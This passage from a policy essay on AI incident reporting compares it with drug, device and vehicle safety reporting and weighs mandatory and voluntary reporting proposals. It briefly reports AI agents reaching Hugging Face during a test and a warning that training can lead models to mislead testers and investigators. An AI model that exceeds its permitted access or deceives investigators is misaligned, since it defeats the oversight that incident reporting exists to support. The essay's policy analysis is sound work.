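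Yet a few reports from outside the industry can matter a great deal. Surgeons used power morcellators to cut up growths in the womb so that they could remove the pieces through small incisions. If a growth contained an undetected cancer, the tool could spread it. The FDA first cleared a power morcellator in 1991. The congressional audit office found that the FDA received no report of spread cancer until December 2013, though hospitals had had a duty to report for more than twenty years. That month Amy Reed, a doctor whose cancer had spread after such an operation, and her husband, the surgeon Hooman Noorchashm, began a public campaign. In April 2014, the FDA discouraged most uses of the tool.

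Drivers have no duty to report, but NHTSA, the US vehicle safety agency, relies heavily on their complaints to find defects. It received nearly 78,000 in 2014. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2015 that one employee did the first screening, at about 330 complaints a day, and passed roughly 10% to specialists. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than 90 seconds for each. Under-reporting is hard to measure because most people with a faulty car take it to a garage.

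An agency can also be slow to act on good evidence from a known organisation. In July 1998 Sam Boyden, an analyst at the insurer State Farm, told NHTSA about 21 cases in which the tread had come off a type of Firestone tyre, mostly on Ford Explorers. NHTSA opened an investigation only in May 2000, after a television report from Houston had prompted many complaints, and Firestone recalled millions of tyres that August. NHTSA might have acted sooner if it had kept a separate queue for reports from identified organisations, but only if someone had been responsible for that queue.

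The United Kingdom has accepted patients' reports of side effects from medicines nationally since 2005. Anthony Avery and colleagues found that patients sent about a fifth of all reports in the first two years. A 2006 review of 37 studies from several countries, by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, found that 94% of side effects went unreported in the median study. The figure was 85% in studies of specific serious reactions. A legal duty to report does not reliably solve under-reporting. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting reactions to vaccines is mandatory.

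Patients sometimes report details that doctors leave out. After a 2002 BBC programme about the antidepressant paroxetine, viewers sent 1,374 emails, which Charles Medawar and colleagues analysed. Many described severe withdrawal symptoms, including sensations like electric shocks in the head. The patients' words conveyed these symptoms much better than the short medical terms in doctors' reports. An AI agency should therefore keep the sender's full description as well as the categories its staff assign.

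### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI agent can be harder to trace and examine than a tyre or a packet of pills, which carries its maker's name and a batch number and can still be examined months later. The agent may leave no name, and the vendor may have replaced the model before anyone investigates. The same prompt can also produce a different answer the next time, so failing to reproduce a fault is weaker evidence against the report than it would be for a brake.

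Medical and vehicle regulators can order recalls and have decades of experience with their products. AI agencies are new, and some have no power over the systems people report. Hospitals also employ staff who recognise a faulty device, whereas the owner of a wedding venue may not realise that a chatbot's answer about a caterer was false.

In other ways, reports about AI should be easier to act on than reports about drugs. A developer that runs its own model can search for the same failure among millions of customers and correct it for all of them, while a drug company can't do this with pills people already have at home. One good report can therefore lead to a much faster fix, though open-weight models lack this advantage.

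### Proposals and objections

#### Near misses and internal use

A September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and follow-up to make sure developers carry out their plans to fix failures. The case for covering internal use is strong, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test.

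Near misses are more contentious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that voluntary channels suit lower-risk events better and that broad mandatory triggers may discourage companies from sharing information. Bommasani and colleagues would also start with a narrow set of harms, because overly broad criteria have buried useful reports in other fields. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports notable support in expert discussions for a middle course, with mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses.

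The objection is weaker for developers than for everyone else. The handful of frontier developers could each send a short list of near misses every month without overwhelming an agency. If every business that uses a chatbot had to report every near miss, the agency would quickly face the flood of reports described above.

#### Attribution, data and legal protection

GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution of agents and rules on which data developers must preserve. Many business customers would object to longer storage, since some use a model only on condition that nobody keeps their prompts. A rule that required developers to preserve data only after a specific notice from an agency would affect far fewer people, but it would not recover data that the developer had never stored.

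GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, meaning legal protection for developers that report, to encourage early and candid reports. This differs from protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith. One model is aviation, where a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days usually escapes the regulator's penalty. That protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

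If reporting an incident gave developers immunity, a careless developer could escape liability by promptly sending an email. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by preventing courts from using the report itself as evidence while leaving the underlying conduct open to penalties and claims. A victim with independent logs could still sue. Developers would get less protection than they might want, but probably enough to make reporting early less risky than staying silent.

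#### Incidents outside the frontier

Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, wrote their memo in response to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models that took large amounts of money and computing to train. They argue that thresholds based on training cost and computing cannot account for AI agents, and that a system's autonomy, its access to tools and the setting in which people use it are better measures of risk. They also want tools that make reporting easier, strong rules on conflicts of interest, and reporting that covers the whole supply chain.

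The amount of computing a model needed is fairly easy to check, but autonomy is a matter of degree, and companies would argue about it. A longer list of those who must report would also include many small firms with little technical knowledge. These are serious objections to a legal duty to report, but they hardly affect voluntary reporting. An agency can accept a report about a small open-weight model without knowing anything about its training.

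Matias and Zhang also warn that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. If they are right, investigators should not depend on a model's explanation of what it did. Records kept by a victim or a hosting company would then be more useful, because the model usually cannot alter them.

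#### A duty for the authority to decide

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez wants credible evidence from a deployer to trigger this evaluation, followed by a reasoned decision within a fixed period. The Act currently sets a period for corrective action but not for the decision. Perez would also have deployers report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time, and would give deployers access to the provider's records of its tests on the system.

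This proposal addresses the authority's freedom to do nothing, and it gives a hospital's evidence some effect beyond the hospital. But "credible" needs a definition. If each of the 101 organisational reports that passed the screen in the example triggered an evaluation, the authority would have to start about two a week, and nearly half would concern nothing serious. A company could also use the procedure to harass a rival.

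An understaffed authority might respond with standard refusal letters. The law could require a short reasoned decision first, and a full evaluation only if the evidence includes logs or a failure that the deployer has reproduced. Article 79 covers more than high-risk systems, but the reports from deployers that Perez wants to strengthen concern only high-risk systems. Most chatbots and coding agents would therefore need a separate rule.

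#### Incidents that cross borders

In May 2026 The Future Society proposed infrastructure spread across several countries that would let governments, international bodies and frontier AI companies detect and respond to AI incidents together. The proposal includes common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing and early warning, which were already aims of The Future Society. According to Perez, it would also give the bodies that have to act a statutory right to incident data.

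The Grok case shows why authorities need to share warnings. Just Security notes that Indonesia's ban could not compel action elsewhere and that the British regulator had no authority abroad. With a shared warning, the first authorities could at least have told others what evidence they had.

Governments may be unwilling to share reports that reveal weaknesses in their infrastructure, and companies may fear that a confidential report in one country will lead to a lawsuit in another. A treaty could take years, but Chatham House suggests that existing institutions could start without one, for instance by extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, add that a trigger for international action works only if the people who must apply it have the necessary data.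 For example, an agency that sees only its own country's reports cannot apply a rule based on the number of countries affected.

### A general duty on deployers or better voluntary reporting

A general duty would require every organisation that uses AI professionally to report serious incidents, whatever the system. This would close the gap for ordinary chatbots and coding agents. Organisations would have to report even when it was inconvenient, and an employee could point to the law if a manager preferred to keep quiet. Medical side effects are under-reported, which suggests that voluntary channels alone will miss most incidents.

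But experience with US hospitals suggests that many deployers would not comply with a general duty to report, and hospitals are far better equipped to recognise a fault than the average small business. Other deployers would report trivial events to be safe. Suppose the duty produced 20,000 extra reports, 50 of them serious. The screen from the earlier example would pass about 1,040 of these to experts, who would find 45 serious cases. If better voluntary intake instead brought in 1,000 extra reports from organisations as careful as those in the earlier example, experts would read 101 and find 54 serious cases.

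The comparison depends on organisations sending those 1,000 extra reports, and many may choose not to. An agency can encourage them by offering a short form, confidentiality and a quick reply, and by showing that earlier reports led to action. In 2024, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, which still looks right.

It probably makes most sense to build the intake first and add a narrow reporting duty once there are staff to read the reports. The duty could require large deployers and hosts to report only deaths, serious injuries and break-ins in which they have reason to suspect an AI system was involved. Small businesses and individuals would still report voluntarily, but the agency would have to review their reports, which California's law does not require. After a year or two, the agency could count the serious cases it first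 heard about from the press or victims when a deployer already knew. If there were many, legislators would have good grounds to extend the duty.
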